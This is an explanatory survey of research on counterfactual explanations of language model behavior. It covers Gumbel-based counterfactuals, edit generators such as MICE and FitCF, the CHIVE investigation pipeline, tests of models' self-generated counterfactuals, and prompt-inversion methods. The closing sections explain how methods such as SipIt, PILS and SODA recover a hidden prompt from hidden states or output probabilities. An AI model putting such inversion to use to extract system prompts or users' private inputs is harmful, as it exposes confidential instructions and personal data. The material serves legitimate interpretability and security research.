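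Reusing Gumbel numbers favors the original reply. Suppose the model chose token A, which had a probability of 0.6, over the only alternative, B. If an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the model will always choose A again with the saved numbers, but with new ones it would choose B 30 percent of the time. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token.

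For some purposes that is an advantage. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show students improved versions of their own essays. The method recovers numbers that would have produced the student's text, changes the prompt to ask for a higher score, and multiplies the numbers by an adjustable factor β. A higher β keeps the new essay closer to the old one. Teachers hired for the study judged the new essays more similar to the students' work than those produced by other methods.

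In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Beckers objects to building this preference into counterfactual explanations, because holding replies close to the original makes it unnecessarily hard to find a small edit with a large effect. Beckers proposes running the model again on the edited prompt and treating the result as something it might have written. Beckers proves that this is the correct way to generate counterfactuals if one regards the sampling as truly random rather than as the output of hidden numbers. The method also works on commercial models whose sampling software is inaccessible.

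The two approaches give the same behavior rates. Suppose the pet shop's model can give only two answers, one about dogs and one about children, and an edit lowers the rate of dog answers from 60 to 40 percent. With two answers, the Gumbel numbers are equivalent to one random number between 0 and 100. The model gives the dog answer to the original prompt when the number is below 60, and to the edited prompt when it is below 40. Over many draws, the model gives the dog answer to the edited prompt 40 percent of the time, as with ordinary resampling.

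The two methods disagree about a single reply. The parent received the dog answer, so the saved number must be below 60, and the chance of getting that answer again after the edit is 40/60, or 67 percent. Beckers's method puts it at 40 percent. The 67 percent also depends on using the Gumbel trick. A different sampler could give the dog answer to the edited prompt only when the number is above 60. It would produce each answer just as often as the Gumbel trick does, but the edit would have changed every dog answer. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both acknowledge that behavior alone cannot show which sampler is right.

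Beckers's objection therefore applies to anyone who recovers the numbers behind one observed reply and judges edits by their effect on that reply, but not to someone who draws new numbers for each pair of runs and compares the rates. In the two-answer example, using the same numbers for both runs in a pair cuts the number of runs needed to measure the 20-point drop with a given precision to a third. The reduction is smaller for long replies because, as Ravfogel and colleagues observe, small differences in wording accumulate quickly.

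### From trained editors to language models

Masking can only remove information, but many useful edits replace it with something new. The first systems to write such edits explained classifiers, which always give the same text the same label, so one run was enough to check an edit. MICE, a 2021 system by Ross and colleagues, first trains a language model called T5 as an editor. It masks the words that most affect the classifier's score for a label, and T5 learns to restore them from the label and the remaining text. To explain a new prediction, MICE masks part of the text, gives T5 a different label to aim for, and collects 15 candidate edits. It uses a binary search to find how little of the text it can mask and still change the prediction. If no candidate has succeeded, it carries the three most promising into the next round.

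In one test, MICE changed the classifier's prediction on all 5,000 film reviews, with edits that averaged 17 percent of a review's length. Without the special training, T5 still changed 99.5 percent of the predictions, but its edits averaged 36 percent. The training therefore improved proximity much more than validity. On multiple-choice reading questions, which were harder, MICE succeeded 91.5 percent of the time with edits that averaged 33 percent. MICE needs gradients to find the words that matter. Gradients measure how the classifier's score responds to tiny changes in its numerical representation of each word, and people who can only send prompts to a commercial model don't have access to them.

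Polyjuice, another system from 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained on examples of counterfactual edits. The user chooses a type of edit and Polyjuice writes it, without trying to change any particular model's prediction. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found that Polyjuice's edits changed the predicted topic of a news article 19 percent of the time and the predicted sentiment of a sentence from a film review 29 percent of the time.

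Wang and colleagues compared Polyjuice with newer methods that prompt a large language model to write the edit. One of these, FIZLE, first prompts the model to list the important words, then to rewrite the text with those words in mind. With Llama3-8B, FIZLE changed more than 93 percent of the labels on both tasks. But in 64.5 percent of the news articles, at least one of the words Llama listed as important did not appear in the article.

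To avoid this, Wang and colleagues take the important words from a small BERT classifier, using scoring methods such as LIME and SHAP. Their full method, FitCF, also shows the language model examples of edits that changed BERT's label. FitCF helped most where FIZLE had done badly. With Qwen2.5-72B on news articles, FIZLE's success rate was 21.5 percent, while FitCF's was between 39 and 77 percent, depending on the scoring method. Words that matter to BERT may not matter to Qwen. This doesn't make an edit invalid, because Qwen itself labels the edited text, but it could direct the search away from what Qwen relies on.

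A method can also reach a high success rate by writing a new text instead of making a small edit. When Qwen2.5-32B edited news articles with FIZLE, the average edit distance was 1.14 times the length of the original. Replacing every word would give a distance of 1 times the length.

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a program that lets a person direct the search. The program uses the grammar of a sentence to decide which words belong together. In "intense pain in the neck", for example, it groups "in" and "neck" into one unit, since deleting only one of them would make the phrase ungrammatical. The user removes or replaces units, looks at the model's new answers, forms a hypothesis and tests it with another edit. Unlike PCE-1, which follows a fixed order, the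 user can respond to a surprising result by trying an edit that isn't on any list of maskings.

### Agents that run the experiments

Language models can now do this kind of investigation themselves. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues released CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that looks for odd behavior in a model and then runs experiments to find its cause. Its four steps are sample, screen, investigate and verify.

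CHIVE first samples 30 replies from the model under study to each of thousands of prompts. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, reads the replies and rates any unexpected behavior from 1 to 5. CHIVE keeps a behavior if it scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30 percent of the replies. For each behavior kept, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that someone could answer from a single reply. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation so that the rates from different experiments are comparable.

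Next, Opus works as an agent, editing the prompt, receiving 30 new replies from the model under study, and using the results to choose its next edit. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the fixed question for every reply. A thorough investigation takes roughly 10 to 15 experiments, some of which test rival explanations. Finally, a judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. CHIVE averages five ratings and keeps investigations that score at least 8. The judge sees the full record of experiments, but it is also Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same problems the investigator missed.

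This process uncovered Gemma's coding mistake. In an animation script of about 50 lines, Gemma misread the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. The name `max` is misleading because the function can return values above `max`. Opus's question for this case was whether a reply described the range as ending at or near `max`.

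Other investigations found causes that were harder to guess. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. Another model replaced the user's data with a sine wave when asked to convert code to MATLAB. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, which suggested a habit specific to MATLAB. PCE-1 could have shown that the word "MATLAB" mattered, but discovering the habit required writing new prompts.

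Because the explanations may be partly wrong, Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments' measured results into claims. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims with changes in between. Renaming Gemma's parameters lowered the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labeled true. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that Opus considered worth testing. The claims serve as questions for testing interpretability tools and as training data for models that predict their own behavior.

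The gap between 15 and 50 points protects the labels against sampling error, though it protects "false" labels less well. With 30 replies to each prompt, an edit that does nothing will appear to shift the rate by 50 points or more at most about once in 7,000 tries. With ten replies, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for the cheaper training data, this can happen up to about 4 percent of the time. A "false" label rules out a large effect but not a modest one. If an edit lowers the true rate from 60 to 40 percent, the measured change will be 15 points or less about a third of the time.

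Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions. One model judge discards vague causes, such as a combination of story elements that somehow leads to a particular character's name. Another discards edits that changed several things at once. For the remaining filter, an agent receives only a description of the edit, writes its own version and runs it on the model. This retests the effect on fresh samples and checks that it doesn't depend on one exact wording. About 90 percent of claims pass this retest. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after the filters and a step that balanced the numbers of true and false claims.

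This selection makes the surviving causes look tidier than the model's behavior as a whole, because the filters tend to remove behaviors that depend on exact wording. Karvonen and colleagues also report that more capable models yield fewer behaviors with a concrete cause. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model they studied, had the fewest claims left from the same set of prompts. They describe most of the behaviors that CHIVE found as fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and unusual choices in short stories.

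An investigation for the test set costs about $1.90 in Claude fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study: 96 cents for the experiments, 75 cents for the five verification ratings and 20 cents for screening. The training data came from shorter investigations at about 90 cents each, or $26,000 for 28,330 of them. Qwen3.5-397B could also act as the investigator, at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a weaker investigator does not make the labels less valid, because the labels come from resampling, but that a stronger one may find more interesting behaviors and test more hypotheses.

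This method misses rare behaviors. Removing a behavior that occurs in 40 percent of replies changes its rate by only 40 points, so the edit can't reach the 50-point change needed for a "true" label. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of ibuprofen in one reply out of fifty, that behavior would not even pass the screening. Karvonen and colleagues would like to include less frequent behaviors, but measuring them with the same precision would take more replies per experiment.

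## Asking the model for its own counterfactual

CHIVE needs a dozen or so experiments to explain one behavior, while asking the model takes a single message. After the odd warning about dogs, the parent could write, "What should I have said to get advice about a child?", and the chatbot might suggest adding the word "son". An edit that a model writes to explain its own behavior is a self-generated counterfactual. The model may only be guessing, so someone still has to test the edit by running the model on the changed message.

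Researchers usually follow three steps:

1. Give the model an input x and record its answer y.
2. Ask the model to rewrite x so that its answer would change, often to a particular target y′. Call the rewritten input x′.
3. Check validity by giving the model x′ as a new question, in a fresh context that contains neither of the first two steps, and seeing whether it now answers y′.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In their example, a model recommends against hiring someone. They ask it to modify the person's résumé until it would recommend hiring them, then give it the modified résumé to see whether it does.

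### Why the check needs a fresh context

Madsen and colleagues warn that a model tested in the same chat may give the opposite answer only because an earlier message asked for it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured how much the earlier messages matter in seven open models, ranging in size from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The tasks included yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, as well as predicting incomes, judging sentiment and solving school math problems.

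In one of the math problems, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally doubles the weight with gummy worms. Llama 70B correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and Llama answered 26 when given the problem in a fresh context. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

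Llama made two mistakes here, one in writing the problem and one in solving it. Validity depends only on the answer the model gives. If Llama had miscalculated and answered 25, its edit would have been valid. Similarly, a revision that started with 3.5 pounds would have been invalid if Llama had got the sum wrong. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked for the final number without any working, which makes arithmetic mistakes more likely. Low validity on math problems therefore partly reflects unreliable arithmetic.

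The preprint of February 2025 gives validity both in a fresh context and with the earlier turns still in view. These are the figures for the four largest models on two of the tasks:

| Model | Math, fresh context | Math, earlier turns in view | Decisions, fresh context | Decisions, earlier turns in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 13% | 61% | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3% | 54% | 84% | 66% |
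| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% | 84% | 67% |
| Mistral 24B | 0% | 86% | 84% | 90% |

On the math problems, every one of Mistral's counterfactuals was wrong, but checking them in the same conversation would have made most of them look right. This is most likely because the conversation still contained the requested number and the model repeated it. On the decisions about people, the earlier turns lowered validity for three of the four models. These models may have tended to repeat their first decision, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Because earlier turns can raise or lower validity, nobody can correct for their effect afterwards.

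Dehghanighobadi and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, because they think the earlier turns should be irrelevant to a math problem. That seems a little harsh, since the earlier turns are part of the input, and a model that has just read a request for a problem with the answer 25 has some reason to answer 25. But the parent who asks the pet shop's chatbot, in the same chat, whether "son" would really have helped may well get a worthless confirmation.

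### Too far or not far enough

A valid edit may still change the input much more than necessary. Mayne and colleagues could measure this because they had run each model on every possible input. In their three tasks, the models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education; whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; and whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. A model's answers for all 1,920 combinations of age and education show its decision boundary, the line between the people it puts above $50,000 and those it puts below.

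The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They asked each model to explain its answers by giving a revised input that would change the answer. Under a separate instruction, they asked for the smallest such revision and told the model how they would measure distance.

The excess distance of a valid counterfactual x′ is how much farther it lies from the original x than the nearest counterfactual, x*:

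excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here d is Gower's distance, so an excess of 1 would be the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. Suppose a model classifies a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk and says it would have answered low risk at 110. If its answer actually changes at 130, and blood pressures in the data span 100 points, the edit covers 25/100 of the range of one of four fields, a distance of 0.0625. The nearest counterfactual is at 0.0125, so the excess distance is 0.05. A doctor who relied on the explanation would think blood pressure had to be 25 points lower to change the model's answer, when 5 points would be enough.

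Without the instruction to keep edits small, the models' edits nearly always changed their answers but were larger than necessary. On the income task, 97 percent of their counterfactuals were valid on average. Across all three tasks, only 2.9 percent exactly matched a nearest counterfactual. With the instruction, exact matches rose to 14.9 percent, but validity on the income task fell to 36 percent. Gemma had the highest exact-match score of any model on any task, 31.5 percent on the income task. DeepSeek-R1 70B's score on that task fell from 19.7 to 4.2 percent when it was asked for the smallest edit.

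The strongest model, o3, changed its answer every time under the open instruction and about 40 percent of the time when asked for the smallest edit:

| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean excess distance, open instruction | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Mean excess distance, smallest edit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exact matches, open instruction | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
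| Exact matches, smallest edit | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46 percent of cases it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This counterfactual is valid, but anyone who knows that big houses cost more could have written it without knowing anything about o3. It doesn't show whether the original house needed one more bathroom or 5,000 more square feet to pass $1.5 million.

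The excess distances of 0.01 and 0.02 greatly overstate performance because the average includes only valid counterfactuals, and a very small edit is valid mostly when the original input was already close to the boundary. A model that always made the same tiny change would score well on the few inputs where it worked. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores how far the failed edits fell short. Exact matches are a fairer test because they are measured over all inputs.

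The trade-off does not seem to depend on the details of the experiment. For Llama on house prices, validity fell from 100 percent to between 12 and 15 percent with each of four distance measures. Rewording each instruction twenty ways made little difference, and neither did sampling the answers at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

### Why models miss their own boundary

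A model could fail this task because it has no stable boundary. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, then asked Llama each one. Llama's answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 versions.

The problem isn't mainly arithmetic either. The researchers gave each model one house and four others, and asked which of the four was nearest by Gower's distance. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The models that write out their reasoning before answering scored between 98 and 100 percent, and the rest between 58 and 72 percent. Poor calculation may have held back the second group, but o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials and still could not find its own decision boundary.

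The models don't seem to try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote on the house price task. The model compared candidate edits and calculated the distances correctly, but it described the decision boundary as belonging to another model that it couldn't inspect, and never predicted whether its own answer would change. Thirty traces from one model are not much evidence, and a trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer, so the researchers also gave the model a six-step plan that told it to predict its own answer to each candidate. It followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the predictions were often wrong.

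Mayne and colleagues find this unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards a model for knowing about the world and never for knowing how it would behave in a separate conversation. If they are right, the weakness may come from a gap in training rather than a limit on what language models can do. The claims from CHIVE's investigations are the kind of training data that is missing. A model's prose explanations may be more reliable than the edits it writes itself, since Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that such explanations help observers predict a model's behavior on related inputs.

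### Whether larger models do better

A study from September 2026 is more optimistic. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of the N inputs for which the model's edit changed its own answer:

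flip rate = (number of inputs with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / N

The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, averaged over three ways of asking for the edit, it rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 percent for Qwen.

Most of that rise happens among small models. Llama 8B already flipped 90 percent of its answers on film reviews, and Llama 70B did no better, though a steady gain of 12 points per doubling would have added 37 points. Qwen's flip rate was flat on both tasks between 32 and 72 billion parameters. Llama kept improving on the sentence pairs, from 63 percent at 8 billion parameters to 89 percent at 70 billion. The smallest models may have failed because a 1-billion-parameter model often struggles to follow instructions.

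Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals, but they tested no model smaller than 27 billion parameters. In the range of sizes that both studies cover, their results mostly agree that size makes little difference.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues seem to disagree with both, because their preprint states that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their results mostly show the opposite. Across three model families and six datasets, the larger model had higher validity in a fresh context in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the smaller one in 5. The statement is probably a slip, since it names Gemma on sentence pairs as an exception, and there the small model did far better.

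The task affects validity more than model size does in this range. With the plain instruction, Llama 70B's counterfactuals were valid 94 percent of the time on sentences from film reviews and 13 percent of the time on math problems. Swapping "dull" for "engaging" can make a negative film review clearly positive, while an edit to the jelly bean problem has to make the answer exactly 25.

The studies also use different standards for a small edit. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes too, and the edits by their larger models still flipped most of those models' answers. But they could not find the nearest counterfactual to a film review, so they counted an edit as a full success even if it changed much more than necessary. They report how much of the original text remained, and say that this does not show the edits were the smallest possible. Mayne and colleagues defined the distance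 in their instruction, and their results showed any overshoot.

The newest models in any of the studies are o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from the first half of 2025, and the September 2026 study used only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. These models' failures are weak evidence about the much stronger models released since, particularly if the failures come from what models are rewarded for in training.

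### Whether a flip rate measures faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it passes the three-step test, and Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness". This usage has some merit, because a self-generated counterfactual is a claim about the model's own behavior, and the claim is false if the answer doesn't change. The test detects false claims without relying on anyone's opinion of how good the explanation sounds.

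But a model can get a perfect flip rate while ignoring the input. A model could replace every negative review with "I loved this film" and every positive review with "I hated this film". Almost every answer would flip, but the edits wouldn't show which words in the review had mattered. Real models sometimes come close to this. o3 gave the same enormous house as its edit for hundreds of different houses. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 27B produced valid counterfactuals for 99 percent of the film review sentences, with an average edit distance of 72 percent of the sentence's length.

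An example in the prompts of Kalyvas and colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale. The original is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience," and the supposedly minimal edit is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The edit replaces or deletes 7 of the original's 11 words. It flips the label from negative to positive, but it can't show whether "dull" was enough to make the review negative, or whether the failure to engage the audience mattered.

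They also never tell the model in their basic prompt that it is explaining itself. They write that a paragraph "was classified as" negative and ask for changes that would make "the classifier" call it positive. A model can do this well by making the paragraph look like a positive review to almost any classifier, so high flip rates under this prompt are poor evidence of self-knowledge.

The flip rate can also be too strict. Suppose the heart disease model's answer changes only when the patient's blood pressure falls to 130, and the model's counterfactual lowers it to 132. The answer stays the same, so the counterfactual counts as a complete failure, even though it changes the right factor and is only two points off. An edit to the patient's cholesterol that had no effect at all would get the same score.

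These problems affect what Kalyvas and colleagues conclude about rationale prompts, which ask the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. They compared the edits with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label. Edits from rationale prompts overlapped most with these passages in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and stayed closest to the original text in 15 of 20. But in 13 of the 20, they flipped fewer answers than edits from a prompt that kept the model's first answer in view while it wrote the edit. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that rationale prompts make explanations look better to people but make them less faithful.

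The evidence for this is mixed. The rationale prompt flipped more answers than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations. It flipped fewer with the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, but in all six of those cases its edits were also closer to the original. Mayne and colleagues' results show that smaller edits flip fewer answers, so the drop may be due to the size of the edits rather than the model naming the wrong words. No one asked people what they thought of these explanations, and overlap with an annotator's marks is at best a stand-in for persuasiveness.

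Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried rationale prompts, with erratic results. Llama 70B's validity on the decisions about people fell from 90 to 47 percent. Mistral 24B's validity on math problems rose from zero to above 70 percent in a fresh context, but fell from 86 to 1 percent when the earlier turns were in view. No other model showed a similar reversal, so it may be an error in the data.

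The flip rate is better described as a measure of validity, and a low rate is still a bad sign. A high rate is informative only after someone has undone the model's changes one at a time and discarded those that weren't needed for the flip. If "The movie was engaging, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" already gets a positive label, the model's other changes don't help explain the flip.

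### Generating many edits and checking each one

If a model's first counterfactual fails, the researcher can ask for another. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. They concluded that self-generated counterfactuals could be faithful and informative if the researcher tailored the prompt to the task and checked the result. Their follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), added models with up to 70 billion parameters and a third task. Many counterfactuals were again invalid, but sampling several candidates at a high temperature and checking each one solved the problem. On average, this was 16 times faster than computing SHAP scores. The paper also gives a formula for estimating how many tries it will take to get a valid counterfactual.

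If each attempt has a 36 percent chance of being valid, the rate for the smallest-edit counterfactuals on the income task, at least one of seven independent attempts would be valid about 96 percent of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because if the model's estimate of its decision boundary is wrong, it may propose the same inadequate change every time. In that case, 36 percent of inputs would succeed on the first attempt and further attempts would not help the rest.

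The first attempt tests whether the model can predict what would change its answer. By the seventh, most of the information about what changes the answer comes from the checks, and the model does what T5 does in MICE, supplying fluent edits for something else to test. A valid counterfactual found this way is therefore no evidence that the model understands its own behavior, though it is still useful to a parent who only wants a question that works. When replies are random, the counterfactual also needs to be retested on fresh samples, like the result of any other search.

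## Generating an input that would have produced the output

Masking, rewording and self-generated counterfactuals all start from the actual prompt, whereas a reconstructed input starts from the reply. The model has no mechanism for working back from a reply y, such as the warning about dogs and ibuprofen, to a question. Reconstructing an input therefore means searching all possible texts x for one with a high p(y | x), the probability that the model answers x with y.

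Many texts usually qualify. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define the set of all of them as

X_y = { x : S(p(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

where S measures how far the model's replies to x are from y, and ε is the largest difference one will accept. If any warning about ibuprofen and dogs will do, the set for the pet shop's reply contains the parent's message, the question about the limping Labrador and a plain instruction to write the warning.

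Someone who wants to know what sort of question leads to the warning can use any input in this set, but a security researcher who wants to know what somebody typed has to recover the original. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input that works may not be the original. A recovered prompt can also be almost right and still fail to produce the reply, for example if it contains the extra word "son".

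### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

The actual prompt is easiest to recover for someone who can see inside the model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the text up to that point. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same last hidden state, a property called injectivity.

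The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The standard components of these models are real-analytic, an especially strong kind of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of θ for which the two states differ, so h is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random parameters, so the model starts outside the set where h is zero, and they show that gradient descent cannot move it into that set. Since there are finitely many prompts up to any given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

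The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. The researchers therefore compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts in six models, and found no pair whose last hidden states were within one millionth of each other, their threshold for a collision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) also found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights instead of its hidden states.

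Their algorithm, SipIt, uses these differences to recover prompts. It needs the hidden states at every position, and works from left to right:

1. Try tokens in the first position until one produces the observed hidden state there.
2. Keep that token and do the same for the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ for trying every possible prompt. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including some made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

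A method can fail to recover a prompt even when it has all the information needed to do so. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered GPT-2 prompts by adjusting a continuous stand-in for each token and converting it to a real token only at the end. This recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token web prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent when the search ran for twice as many steps and tested up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose numerical representations are close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

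Someone who has only a chatbot's reply has none of these hidden states. SipIt would not work even with the last state alone, because it could no longer check one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering the input from that state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

Some services reveal the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a version of T5 to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In 2025, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues found a way to use the probabilities for many more tokens of the reply (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*).

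Their method depends on how a model produces probabilities. It multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights wᵢ for each token i, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities pᵢ. Subtracting the log probability of one fixed token, here called V, leaves

log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

Each difference is a linear function of h. If h has D numbers, D suitable differences are normally enough to determine it, given the weights. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this means collecting about 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277. Even without the weights, the D differences contain the same information as h in another form.

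Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS, compresses the probabilities at each step of the reply in this way and feeds the sequence to a T5 model. They trained T5 on 2 million instructions to output the original instruction. With 64 steps of the reply, PILS exactly recovered 51 percent of unseen instructions to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23 percent for the best version of the 2023 method. With only one step, PILS recovered 24 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the later steps. Nazir and colleagues suggest that a reply may not reflect some parts of the prompt until it is well under way.

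On two collections that were not in the training data, PILS recovered 60 percent of coding requests but only 13 percent of messages from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. It also did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 33 percent of instructions.

A trained inverter has to learn what prompts usually look like, which is little help with an unusual one. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, search for each prompt from scratch instead. Their algorithm, SODA, looks for an input x′ that reproduces the probabilities the original input x led to:

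Φ(x′) = Σᵢ d( p(· | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

Here d is a distance between two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. SODA needs access to the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Fill each position of the prompt with an equal mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Run the model on these mixtures, measure Φ, and use gradients to adjust the mixtures.
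3. Replace each mixture with its strongest token and run the model on the resulting text. If Φ is practically zero, stop.
4. Otherwise return to step 2. After every 1,500 rounds, start again from random mixtures.

The main tests used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and prompts of 1 to 10 random tokens. SODA recovered 79.5 percent of the prompts exactly from the full probabilities for a single output token, while the next-best method recovered 19.7 percent. SODA did better on natural text, recovering 87.6 percent of excerpts from Reddit comments and 95.7 percent of excerpts from children's stories. Skapars and colleagues suspect that a model's probabilities carry more information about the kind of text it learned from.

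Longer prompts were much harder to recover, as these results for random tokens show:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 98.5% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.7% | 92.2% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.2% | 67.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 XL was easier to invert than the smaller Qwen model, whose vocabulary is three times as large. With repeated restarts, SODA recovered some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens, but that is shorter than many chatbot messages, let alone a system prompt. SODA also needs the prompt's length in advance. A failed search could mean that the prompt has a different length or that the search missed it.

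When SODA did match the probabilities, it had always found the original prompt. The injectivity result explains why. The full probabilities for one token are normally enough to determine the last hidden state, and only one prompt produces that state.

### Why a short reply is not enough

A reply in plain text contains much less information. There are about 127 trillion possible three-token prompts in GPT-2's vocabulary, but only 50,257 possible first tokens for the reply. If the model always picks its most likely token, each first token follows an average of 2.5 billion of these prompts. Longer replies could in principle distinguish more prompts, but models often give the same answer to different questions. Suppose a model gives the answer "Yes" a probability of 0.91 after one prompt and 0.92 after another. The hidden states differ, but the visible reply to both prompts is "Yes".

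For plain text, SODA has to use a weaker objective, which assumes that the model always picks its most likely token:

Φ_text(x′) = Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

This is zero when every token of the reply is the model's first choice after x′. The original prompt meets this condition, but so does every other prompt that leads to the same reply. Skapars and colleagues measured how much extra information helped with random prompts of up to three tokens:

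| What SODA receives for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the token itself | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The score of the top token | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The scores of the top 10 tokens | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| The scores of all 50,257 tokens | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

One complete set of scores was far more useful for recovering the prompt than 100 tokens of text. SODA recovered only 3.6 percent of prompts of up to 10 random tokens when it had 25 tokens of text to work from.

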